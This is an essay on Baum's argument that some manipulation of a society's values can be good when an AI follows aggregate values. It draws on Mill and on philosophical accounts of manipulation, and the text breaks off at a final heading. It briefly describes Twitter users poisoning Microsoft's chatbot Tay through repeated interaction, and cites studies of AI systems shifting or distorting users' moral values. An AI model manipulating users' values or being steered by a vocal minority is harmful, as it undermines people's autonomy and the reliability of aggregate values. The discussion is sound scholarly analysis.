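# Can manipulating moral values be good? Ethics education, persuasion and AI that follows society's values

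## AI systems that follow society's values, and what it means to manipulate them

Social choice ethics is the view that decisions should follow some combination of the ethical values that members of a society hold. Elections are a familiar example, in which a counting rule turns citizens' votes into one result and the winners govern. Markets are another, in which buyers influence the economy through their spending, though rich buyers have more influence than poor ones. The study of such procedures dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and its modern form to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951.

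Several researchers have proposed building AI systems that learn what people value and act on the combined result, the aggregate values of the society, instead of following a moral code written by their designers. But people's values change, and anyone who deliberately changes them also changes what the AI does. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, uses "manipulation" for all such influence and says that some of it, such as ethics teaching, is good. If he is right, a flat ban on manipulating values would forbid too much, and anyone who wants to keep propaganda from influencing such an AI needs a way to distinguish it from teaching.

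### The proposals

Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) observed that two well-known ideas in AI ethics, bottom-up ethics and coherent extrapolated volition, had the structure of social choice, although their literatures hardly mentioned it. In bottom-up ethics, the AI learns right and wrong by interacting with people, much as a child does, whereas in top-down ethics the designers pick the moral theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed the second, more ambitious idea for AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI would act on what it predicts people would choose if they "knew more, thought faster" (quoted in LessWrong, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*) and were closer to the people they would like to be, rather than on the values they hold now.

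This draws on reflective equilibrium, a notion that philosophers take from John Rawls. It is the state in which further information, argument or reflection would no longer change a person's moral views. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the job as overlaying the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and taking whatever has the most coherent support among them.

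*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) added two more proposals to the list. The first comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he wants machines whose "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". This counts as social choice, but promoting human interests would not, since people do not always value what is good for them. The second is value alignment, the general project of matching an AI's values to some other set of values. It counts as social choice when those values belong to a population, with a single user as the limiting case, but not when they come from a fixed moral theory.

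Part of the appeal of AI that follows society's values is fairness. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Some designers would also rather not do ethics, and social choice seems to let them pass ethical questions to society. Others expect a crowd to judge better than a few engineers would. Baum replies that this last reason requires a standard of "better", and that it would be circular to let the crowd set that standard. He also argues, at greater length, against the idea that designers can pass ethical questions to society.

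### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A designer who chooses social choice ethics still has to decide whose values count (standing), how to find out each individual's values (measurement), and how to combine those values into one result (aggregation).

Baum's running example is the self-driving car, which can go faster for the sake of its passengers or slower for the sake of everyone else. In a small version with invented numbers, a fleet of these cars needs one default speed for a country road. Three people ride in the cars, and two others live beside the road and don't drive. When the riders drive themselves, they go 70, 60 and 70 km/h, but they say a car ought to go 70, 60 and 40 there. The third rider is an environmentalist who drives faster than she thinks she should. Both residents say a car ought to go 30.

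| Standing | Measurement | Aggregation | Default speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders only | Watch them drive | Median | 70 |
| Riders only | Ask them | Median | 60 |
| Riders and residents | Ask them | Median | 40 |
| Riders and residents | Ask them | Mean | 46 |

The result falls from 70 to 40 across the rows, even though everyone's values stay the same. Each row is a defensible reading of "what society wants". The choices also interact. For example, a designer who measures values by watching people drive in effect denies standing to the residents, who do not drive.

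Real measurements can disagree far more than these. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of time preference, which is how much less people care about a gain or loss because it lies in the future. The annual discount rates in those studies ran from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of that spread came from how the studies asked people about their preferences. Aggregation can also fail outright. In Condorcet's paradox, one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no first choice.

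Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the process itself by having the AI ask society who should count and how, because a process needs rules before it can produce any answer. Democracies face the same problem when they decide who votes on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, an AI that polls people about standing must first have a list of people to poll. So the designers have to settle all three choices before they collect any values, on some basis other than society's aggregate values, which do not exist yet. Baum concludes that social choice can at most reduce how far designers impose their own ethics on everyone else. Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) have since argued similarly, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that pooling people's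 judgments only moves the moral commitments, often to where they are hard to see.

Coherent extrapolated volition is itself a choice about how to measure society's values, and it requires further choices, such as whether people do their imaginary extra thinking alone or in groups, and for how long. It is also not obvious that the extra thinking improves people's values. Seth Baum's counterexample is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children, so humanity ought to die out. Most people would say the view he presumably held before was better. Nobody seems to know how common such cases are.

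### Manipulation, broad and narrow

The 2020 paper took people's values as given. The 2024 paper, published in print in 2025, examines what happens when someone tries to change the result, much as security testers look for ways to break a system.

Baum's paper defines manipulation in two ways that do not quite match. In the introduction, a manipulation is an action that alters aggregate values so that the outcome suits the manipulator better. Later, it is any action that can alter a social choice process. A lecturer who wants her students to think harder, but does not mind what they conclude, manipulates only under the later definition. Baum relies on this broader definition when he says that not all manipulation is unethical.

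Philosophers usually use "manipulation" more narrowly, for influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion (offering reasons that the other person can assess) and that people commonly think objectionable, such as deception or emotional pressure. "Good manipulation" sounds close to a contradiction in this sense, but the broad sense includes any good ethics seminar. Baum prefers the broad sense partly because he then doesn't have to draw the blurry lines between persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Social choice theorists use the word differently, for tactical voting, in which a voter misstates her preferences to get a better result.

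Baum classifies manipulations by which of the three choices they affect and by whether they change the system's design or its implementation. Design means the rules the developers build in, and implementation means what happens when the system applies fixed rules to actual people.

| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
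| Aggregation | Gerrymander, i.e. group people so that one side's values weigh more | None |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change in how values combine, such as hacking the software that counts them, as a change of design. That is debatable when the rule for combining values doesn't limit how often each person counts. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to talk obscenely by engaging with it repeatedly. Because Tay learned from each interaction, a vocal minority outweighed everyone else without changing the rule. In an earlier paper, Baum classes Tay under aggregation, while noting that Microsoft had probably not thought of it as an exercise in ethics. Tay therefore seems to fit the empty cell.

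Killing is the extreme case. Suppose an AI follows the aggregate values of everyone now alive, and someone who wants it to adopt a certain ethical framework kills everyone who supports a different one. The AI measures the survivors' values, finds that they all support the killer's framework, and acts on it. The AI has followed its rule correctly, but the rule creates a motive to kill. Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI research and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a very powerful AI and, to be fair, gives standing to all living humans. The second then kills the population of the first and gets an AI that follows its own people's values. He thinks the general prohibition on murder would tend to deter this, but less reliably when the killers would gain control over the most powerful system in the world.

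Past killings also affect who has standing. Baum says that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do, and that many more Indigenous people would be alive to consult today without the genocides against them. A system that polls living people therefore starts from a population shaped by those genocides. Milder ways of affecting standing include telling opponents the wrong day to vote, refusing employees time off to vote and, more acceptably, encouraging everyone to vote.

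Ethics education belongs under the implementation of measurement. The label is slightly misleading because the instrument doesn't change. The same people have standing, they answer the same survey questions, and the same formula combines their answers, but the answers differ because the people have changed. Forced assimilation, propaganda and disinformation belong in the same cell for the same reason.

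In one version of the country road example, riders and residents all answer a survey question and the median answer sets the default speed. An ethics course could lower the second rider's answer from 60 to 30 by giving him arguments about the risks he imposes on residents. A disinformation campaign could have the same effect by feeding him invented accident figures. Either way, the default speed falls from 40 to 30 and the survey data are identical, so an AI that sees only the survey cannot distinguish the course from the campaign. The taxonomy cannot distinguish them either, because it records only where an influence enters the process. Baum offers three separate tests for whether an influence is good, along with some remedies.

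### What exists now

In 2024, Baum wrote that few AI social choice systems were in operation, and that those few were used mainly for research. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, describe some of them. In one design, people compare pairs of outcomes that a self-driving car might face, and an algorithm learns a model of each person's preferences. When a real dilemma arises, the models vote on their behalf. Another project used the judgments of paid online workers to break ties in an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients.

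Whether commercial AI systems already use social choice depends on what qualifies, though. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and a statistical model combines their choices. Huang, Liao and colleagues point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that many versions of this method rest on ideas from social choice theory. If those versions qualify, social choice reached commercial products some time ago, but the only preferences counted were those of the raters each company engaged.

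Their own experiment was more deliberate. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. The three choices are all there to see:

- For standing, the researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.
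- For measurement, they used Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. They started it off with 21 statements of their own, and the participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation left 275 statements.
- For aggregation, they used a score called group-aware consensus.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over the groups $g$, of the estimated probability that a random member agrees with it:

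$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

There turned out to be two groups. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in both scores 0.81, while one that everybody in one group accepts, but only 60 per cent of the other, scores 0.60. The researchers took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first statement gets in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, but it requires much more than a majority, and a modest minority in the smaller group can keep a statement out. Contested values are therefore excluded. Anthropic reported that a statement putting the common good before individual rights failed for lack of consensus, and so did one putting individual liberty before collective welfare.

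Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. Both were research models, but Anthropic added one principle, which encourages respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models and credited this research for it.

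OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examines something closer to a deployed system. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and found that they agreed about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the document matches people's views because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

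OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, reviewed them internally, and adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. One worry in the review was whether more permissive rules would enable mass manipulation on its platform. Participants, who were ranking four answers, had no reason to consider that risk. The adopted changes are relevant to deployed models because, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation. The participants have what Baum calls standing, but OpenAI can veto any change based on their values before it reaches the model.

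Developments in 2026 have not removed that veto. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a prototype method and a dataset that capture the reasons behind people's rankings as well as the rankings themselves. In January Anthropic published a new, 84-page constitution for Claude, which it calls the "final authority" on how the model should behave. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), but one of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not claim it flows "from the governed". Anthropic has also consulted far more people through surveys. A company statement reprinted in Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* lists a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and a separate public survey of 52,000 Americans, and promises public reports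 on what the company does in response. Both surveys focused mainly on people's hopes and fears about AI and were not votes on Claude's principles.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would go further. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three constitutions. Developers who wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. Before choosing, the members would spend three months in briefings, with materials compiled by experts from government and industry. Whoever wrote those materials would be manipulating the council in the broad sense of the word, and Frazier counts the briefings among the council's safeguards.

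## The argument that some influence on values should be encouraged

Baum's argument takes up only a few sentences, split between two sections of his paper, and he never sets it out formally. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Any action that can alter a social choice process is a manipulation in the broad sense.
2. Ethics teaching and research change the values of students and philosophers.
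3. If an AI follows the aggregate values of a society that includes those students and philosophers, a change in their values can alter what the AI does.
4. So ethics teaching and research are manipulations.
5. Ethics teaching and research are good and deserve encouragement.
6. So some manipulations are good and deserve encouragement.
7. So a ban on all manipulation would forbid something that deserves encouragement.

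Baum concludes that designers have to tell good manipulations from bad and neutral ones. He adds that they cannot leave this to the AI, because it is another value judgement they must make when they design the system.

An AI's design determines whether a change in people's values can alter what it does. An AI that followed a fixed moral theory would behave the same whatever ethics students came to believe, and Baum thinks coherent extrapolated volition might not be open to this influence either.

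It also matters which of Baum's two definitions of manipulation the argument uses. The list above uses the later, broader one. The definition in his introduction requires a result that suits the manipulator, so someone using it could praise the course of a lecturer with no preferred conclusion and still want to ban all manipulation. Under that definition, Baum would need the example of a teacher who wants to win students over, such as a utilitarian who hopes that they will leave as utilitarians. He defends such people, saying that supporters of an ethical framework are supposed to explain their reasons to others. So the argument works on either definition, but on the introduction's definition it works only for readers who approve of partisan teaching, and probably fewer readers do.

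The last step is weaker than it looks, because rules often forbid harmless things when sorting them from harmful ones is too hard. A court may bar its judges from accepting any gift from a litigant, and the rule isn't wrong just because a box of chocolates would be harmless. Rejecting a ban on all manipulation is therefore justified only if the good influence it would prevent is worth the effort of telling it apart from the bad.

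### Baum's reasons for valuing teaching and debate

Baum writes that, at least among humans, individuals do not "come prepackaged with fixed moral views" and rely on open debate to refine their thinking. This openness to change also allows chatbots to influence adults' values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgement were still present 14 days after people had talked to a chatbot.

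His next reason is that moral philosophy advances by argument. Supporters of each framework explain why they hold it, and others weigh those reasons as they work toward reflective equilibrium. Preventing this would stop actual people from doing the kind of reflection that coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to simulate.

Finally, Baum says that a healthy deliberative democracy needs persuasive rhetoric. This argument fits oddly with social choice theory, which Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, described as seeking the best compromise between private interests that it takes as given. Deliberative democrats want public debate to change what people want before they vote. Baum is thus defending influence on a social choice process with an idea from a rival tradition, and someone who liked social choice because it takes people's preferences as given need not accept that defense.

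These reasons rely heavily on common opinion. Baum writes that ethics research and education are "generally taken to be a good thing", and later admits that he has discussed good and bad manipulations only informally. A reader who doubts that the teaching is worth protecting will find little here to persuade them. John Stuart Mill makes a fuller case in *On Liberty* (1859), which Baum does not cite.

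### Mill on open discussion

In his second chapter, Mill gives four grounds for letting people express any opinion. A suppressed opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth missing from the prevailing opinion. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it. In time they also forget what it means, and it stops affecting what they do. Mill's example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed but judged their own conduct by the customs of their nation, class or profession.

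Mill's first ground, that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he is infallible, bears most on a ban. He considers the objection that governments already act on fallible judgements when they levy taxes or go to war, and so may also suppress dangerous opinions. He answers that people may act on an opinion because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but that this is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

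The same distinction applies to an AI that acts on aggregate values. People have some reason to trust those values as long as anyone is free to argue against them. If a ban stopped those arguments, that reason would disappear and mistakes in the values would tend to persist, including mistakes about which influences to ban. The box of chocolates is a poor comparison because a judge who turns down chocolates loses very little, while a society that banned all influence on values would lose its main way of finding out that its values were wrong.

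Mill sets a high standard for hearing the other side, though. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", he writes. He thinks students should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who present them with refutations attached. Many ethics courses would not meet this standard, so Mill's argument supports courses that do more than it supports ethics education in general.

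He also thinks that discussion often hardens committed people instead of converting them, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from an opponent. The people who benefit, in his view, are calmer bystanders. This may be good enough for an AI that counts everyone's values, since that includes the values of bystanders.

Mill mostly argues against silencing people, whereas Baum says that some influence on values deserves encouragement. Mill comes closer to Baum's position when he says that if an important truth has no opponents, its supporters should invent some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find.

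### A ban would forbid its own defence

Baum remarks that his own paper may change the values of some of its readers. Someone who writes a paper in favor of a ban on influencing values may do the same, since she wants readers to care more about keeping values free from interference and less about any moral progress the ban would prevent. She could change aggregate values by convincing enough readers, or the process itself by convincing the designers. Both count as manipulation in the broad sense, so the ban would forbid her paper.

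Anyone who argues for a ban on influencing values breaks the ban by arguing for it. That is awkward, but it doesn't show that the ban is a bad rule. A librarian who shouts for silence breaks his own rule, yet the rule may still make the library better. The ban's advocate could ask for a single exception, make her case and then say no more. Designers could also impose the ban without arguing for it.

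Once a ban on all influence over values was in force, nobody could defend it against doubters, or propose repealing it if it went wrong, without breaking it. To avoid this, its supporters would have to allow argument about which influences to permit. This argument is hard to separate from argument about right and wrong in general, since people disagree about an influence partly because they disagree about the values it spreads. With an exception that wide, the ban would no longer cover all influence.

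### Freezing present values is not neutral

Society's values already reflect earlier influence, so a ban on further influence would not leave them uninfluenced. Suppose a ban comes into force the day after the disinformation campaign on the country road. Showing the second rider the real accident figures would raise the default speed from 30 km/h back to 40, but that is also influence, so the ban would forbid it and protect the campaign's result.

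Baum's example is on a far larger scale. Genocides killed many Indigenous people, which reduced the weight of Indigenous peoples' values in any count of the living. He says an AI that makes no allowance for these genocides effectively accepts that "might makes right", because military victors gain extra influence on its ethics. He admits that it is hard to say how much larger the Indigenous population would otherwise be, partly because imported diseases might have killed many people even if the European migrants had meant no harm.

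Violence has also shaped what people believe today. Mill calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that experience refutes. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thinks Protestantism would most likely have disappeared from England if Queen Mary had lived longer. If he is right, the present values that a survey measures depend partly on which persecutors persisted.

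An AI that goes by people's initial values can also make matters worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an imaginary user, Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more conspiracy theories if his AI shows them to him. An AI that goes by his initial preferences won't show him any if he starts out without such beliefs, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep showing them. Bob is only one person, but an AI tied to a society's values on a fixed date could go wrong in the same way if someone had already distorted those values.

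It is not clear what uninfluenced values would look like. Children will pick up values from somebody, whatever the rules are. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI may shift a user's preferences. It measures the shift against a baseline that depends on the setting. In some settings the baseline is minimal intervention, but in education it may be what a human tutor would have done.

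But none of this excuses new influence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a man on a crowded subway train cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, some accidental non-rational influence is unavoidable, but that alone doesn't justify using it deliberately. Someone might also prefer a freeze as the lesser evil if she expected the next ten years of propaganda to distort values more than past conquests have. She would then be making a debatable prediction rather than staying neutral.

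### Objections and replies

People who complain about manipulation don't have ethics seminars in mind. A critic could therefore accuse Baum of equivocation, which means using a word in one sense to prove a claim and in another to make the claim interesting. "Some manipulation is good" sounds surprising because "manipulation" normally suggests something underhand. The critic would say Baum has shown only that some influence is good, which few people doubted.

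Other writers use "manipulation" as broadly as Baum does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the evolutionary psychologist David Buss, who uses it more or less as a synonym for "influence", and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who applies it to calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes better. But the article points out that a neutral definition still leaves one to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

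Baum could make the same argument without the word "manipulation". *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses separate terms for preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. In those terms, Baum would be saying that some preference change is permissible and even welcome, which would avoid the objection that he stretches the meaning of "manipulation".

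His opponent is also more realistic than the critic suggests. A security engineer who has only the survey data might well treat every deliberate attempt to shift the results as an attack, since the data look the same whatever caused the shift. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when its user's preferences can change, and some discouraged influence so strongly that in many settings the AI's best policy was to do nothing. The argument works against proposals like these, but not against someone who only wants to ban deception and emotional pressure.

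Another worry is that Baum takes moral improvement for granted. He says ethics research is vital for progress in moral philosophy, but a sceptic may think a course merely replaces one set of values with another that is no better. Others will find his view condescending. Equality by Lot's *The ideology behind the notion of the deliberative transformation* (2026) criticises deliberative democrats for not trusting citizens to represent their own values and interests until they have deliberated.

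A sceptic who holds that no values are better than any others cannot object that influence makes people's values worse. She can say that it is unfair or violates their autonomy, but then she is assuming that fairness and autonomy are better than the alternatives.

The argument may also work on a much weaker assumption, that people's values improve when they correct factual errors and contradictions. People make both kinds of mistake and often want to know when they have. The second rider, for example, would presumably want someone to tell him that the accident figures were invented. Teaching can sometimes bring about this kind of improvement, and a total ban would hinder it. Baum's talk of progress in moral philosophy probably requires a stronger assumption, that one moral outlook can be better than another even when both are consistent and well informed.

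Mill could be condescending. He thought that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because it assumes only that anyone may be wrong, including the person who wants to correct others. The charge of condescension applies more strongly to people who organise a discussion because they expect the participants to end up agreeing with them.

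Encouraging influence also favours people who already have an audience. A lecturer may reach thirty students in a term, while a television channel or a popular chatbot reaches millions. Baum makes this complaint about propaganda and forced assimilation, which he says favour money, political control and unscrupulous tactics over stronger moral arguments. But universities and publishers also give some people an audience, and the people with the best arguments may not be the ones who become professors.

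*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a related worry about AI systems that take their values from free-form text. This text is often full of ideological slogans, and the systems cannot distinguish a slogan from the value behind it. Lobbying can therefore pull their behaviour towards the values of "anyone with cultural power or political capital".

A ban would preserve this advantage, however, because the powerful would keep what they had gained through earlier influence while everyone else lost the means of catching up. In a plain-language summary of his paper, Baum gives the women's suffrage movement as his example of a good manipulation. Women could not vote on whether to extend the vote to women, so they had to change the minds of men who could.

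Mill noticed something similar about calls for temperate debate. People object to abuse from the unpopular side, while the prevailing side gets away with it and is even praised for honest zeal. He thought that on the great open questions of politics, whichever opinion is in the minority at the time should be encouraged as well as tolerated. That would mean giving weaker voices more of a hearing, although encouragement would not give a lecturer the reach of a popular chatbot. I think this is the objection that Baum's argument is weakest against.

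Propagandists can also use the argument. According to Law & Liberty, Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, held that education and propaganda differ only in point of view, since people call a message education when they believe in it and propaganda when they don't. Whoever ran the disinformation campaign could then argue that because some changes in values should be encouraged, the change their campaign caused should be too.

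But the conclusion doesn't follow, because some influences on values can be good without all of them being good. The propagandist has to show that his campaign is one of the good ones, and Baum's argument doesn't help him do that. It doesn't help the lecturer either. The argument favors her work over his only because Baum assumes from the start that work like hers is good.

Carroll and colleagues found much the same limit in their mathematics. They could retell Bob's story so that the influence seemed desirable without changing the mathematical structure, which suggests that the structure alone may not determine whether an influence is good.

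People who try to persuade others differ in their methods, even if Bernays is right about how people use the two words. Mill says the gravest offences are arguing sophistically, suppressing facts or arguments, misstating the case and misrepresenting the opposing opinion. Inventing accident figures clearly belongs with these. But Mill warns that people so often commit such offences in good faith that calling them culpable is rarely justified, and that the law should not interfere.

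### What the argument rules out

The argument refutes a ban on every action that changes what an AI does by changing people's values, but it does not justify any particular influence. A given ethics course may still be indoctrination, which gets people to hold a belief independently of the reasons for it. Designers could still forbid disinformation or forced assimilation. They could also allow an influence until someone shows that it is bad, or discount it until someone shows that it is good. The argument does not favor either rule.

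*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, gives an example of a narrower rule. Its criteria for identifying conversations in which an AI distorts a user's values exclude "genuine moral learning", in which the user thinks over the AI's perspective and feels that the new view represents their own values. They also exclude cases in which the user's values change because the AI corrects a factual misunderstanding. By this standard, a student who thinks hard and leaves an ethics course with new views has not had her values distorted. But the second rider's values might not count as distorted either, if he had thought carefully about the invented accident figures and sincerely felt that his new answer was his own.

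## Telling good influence from bad by its method

Most people would say that the ethics course and the disinformation campaign differ in method, because the lecturer gives the second rider reasons and the campaign tells him lies. If that is the difference, designers could accept or reject an influence by its method, without first deciding whether the resulting values are good.

Real teaching usually mixes good and bad methods. Suppose a university lecturer who thinks it is wrong to eat meat spends a week of her ethics course on the subject. She assigns an article that argues for her view and leaves out the main replies to it, shows footage from a slaughterhouse and leads a discussion. She hopes her students will come to agree with her and doesn't hide it, but she grades their essays on the quality of the argument, not the conclusion. Researchers have measured the effect of a real class of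 this kind on students' diets, but fair teaching and trickery could both produce the same change.

The narrow sense of manipulation ought to help here, but philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative in that sense. What counts as manipulation in the lecturer's week depends on which account is used.

### Getting around reason

The old idea that manipulation bypasses reason, taken literally, leaves out most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. It covers only influence that changes people's behaviour with no input from their deliberation, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising are popularly thought to do. Nagging and guilt trips don't work that way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and neither does anything in the lecturer's week.

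A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. By that standard the footage looks manipulative, because the students already know that slaughterhouses kill animals, and much of what the film adds is horror rather than information. But plenty of acceptable persuasion works this way. Graphic warnings about texting while driving may tell drivers nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulative.

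The Golden Rule is an even harder case, because so much ordinary moral teaching relies on it. A parent who asks a child how he would like it if someone took his toy wants him to imagine a feeling, and expects that feeling, rather than evidence, to change his mind. The lecturer similarly asks her students to imagine how a pig feels. If such appeals are manipulation, almost all moral education involves some manipulation.

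One way to repair this account is to count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that horror at real cruelty is a rational response. But then someone has to decide which emotions are fitting, which is close to the question the account was supposed to answer. For example, whether the students' horror is fitting depends on how much the suffering of pigs matters, which is the question the class is about.

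Other philosophers say that manipulators make people's reasoning worse rather than bypass it. Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks a manipulator exploits someone's ability to respond to reasons in order to make him respond badly. This fits disinformation much better. The invented accident figures did not bypass the second rider's reason. He may have reasoned quite well from them and gone wrong only because they were false.

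### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are unaware of and could not easily discover. Students can see the footage and the grading. The article is a less clear case, because they cannot see what it leaves out. But they know the lecturer's opinion and could find the replies in a few minutes, so the influence is probably not hidden. It would have been closer to manipulation if she had introduced the article as a balanced survey.

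Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often done openly. One of his examples is a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. Another is a man who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion. A third, borrowed from other philosophers, is wartime Japanese propaganda that promised good treatment to African American soldiers who deserted. The Black soldiers knew it was a trick, but the propagandists were counting on white soldiers to distrust their Black comrades anyway.

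Klenk also objects that Susser and his colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it stays hidden. On that view, a car salesman hasn't manipulated a customer who sees through his flattery, whatever he intended. This seems to make victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation by noticing it. Klenk worries that governments would choose the easier option of educating the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

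### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance. On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from what they themselves consider the ideal settings. Noggle bases this reliance on the influencer's own view on lying, since someone who says something false but believes it has not lied.

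On this account, the same technique can be manipulation or honest counsel. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that the listener feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this non-rational moral persuasion, but not manipulation. Showing the slaughterhouse footage is similar, provided the lecturer thinks the slaughterhouse is typical and the horror proportionate. If she picked the worst plant in the country, knowing it was exceptional, she was manipulating her students. Leaving out the replies to the article is harder to excuse, because Noggle treats the deliberate omission of relevant information as indirect deception. It was manipulation if she left them out because they might convince someone, but not if she did so because she thinks they are worthless.

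Other versions of the trickery account would count different lecturers as manipulators. Claudia Mills says that manipulators present reasons they know to be bad as good ones, since "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". That describes a lecturer who assigns a weak article because beginners find it convincing. Anne Barnhill adds that the resulting fault is typically not in the target's own interest. This makes the class hard to classify, since giving up meat is mostly for the animals' sake. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share, so a lecturer who has shown the film so often that it no longer moves her might break them.

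Judging influencers by their own beliefs has an uncomfortable result, which Noggle accepts. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not acting manipulatively, because he thinks the fears are appropriate. Noggle says that the racist might be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, but that his vice is racism. Similarly, whoever invented the accident figures manipulated the second rider, but a neighbour who believed the figures and passed them on did not.

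Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer cannot ignore whether her beliefs about the ideal are valid. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, based on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. But under that standard, the lecturer's innocence depends on whether she is right about meat.

### Pressure and mistakes

The graded essays involve little trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a patient who agrees to take a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has not convinced him, and he could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. They use the term "manipulation" for such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion.

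A student who writes what her lecturer wants to hear is in much the same position as the patient. Marking the quality of the argument removes the pressure only if students believe the lecturer marks that way, and they may not, because they know her opinion. Her openness about it counted in her favour on the question of hidden influence, but here it is a drawback. The discussion can also exert pressure if most of the class nods along and a dissenter has to explain himself. But most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that some manipulation consists of it, so the article or the film could still be manipulative without applying any.

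In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Trickery produces faulty beliefs and feelings. Pressure, he thinks, works through weakness of will, when people act against their own better judgement. A student makes this kind of mistake if she thinks she ought to write what she believes but gives in to her lecturer's pressure for the sake of a good mark. If another student calmly decides that the mark matters more than candour, she makes no such mistake, so on this definition the lecturer has not manipulated her, even if the two essays are identical. However, it is far from obvious that pressure always works through weakness of will.

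### Carelessness, and doing without a definition

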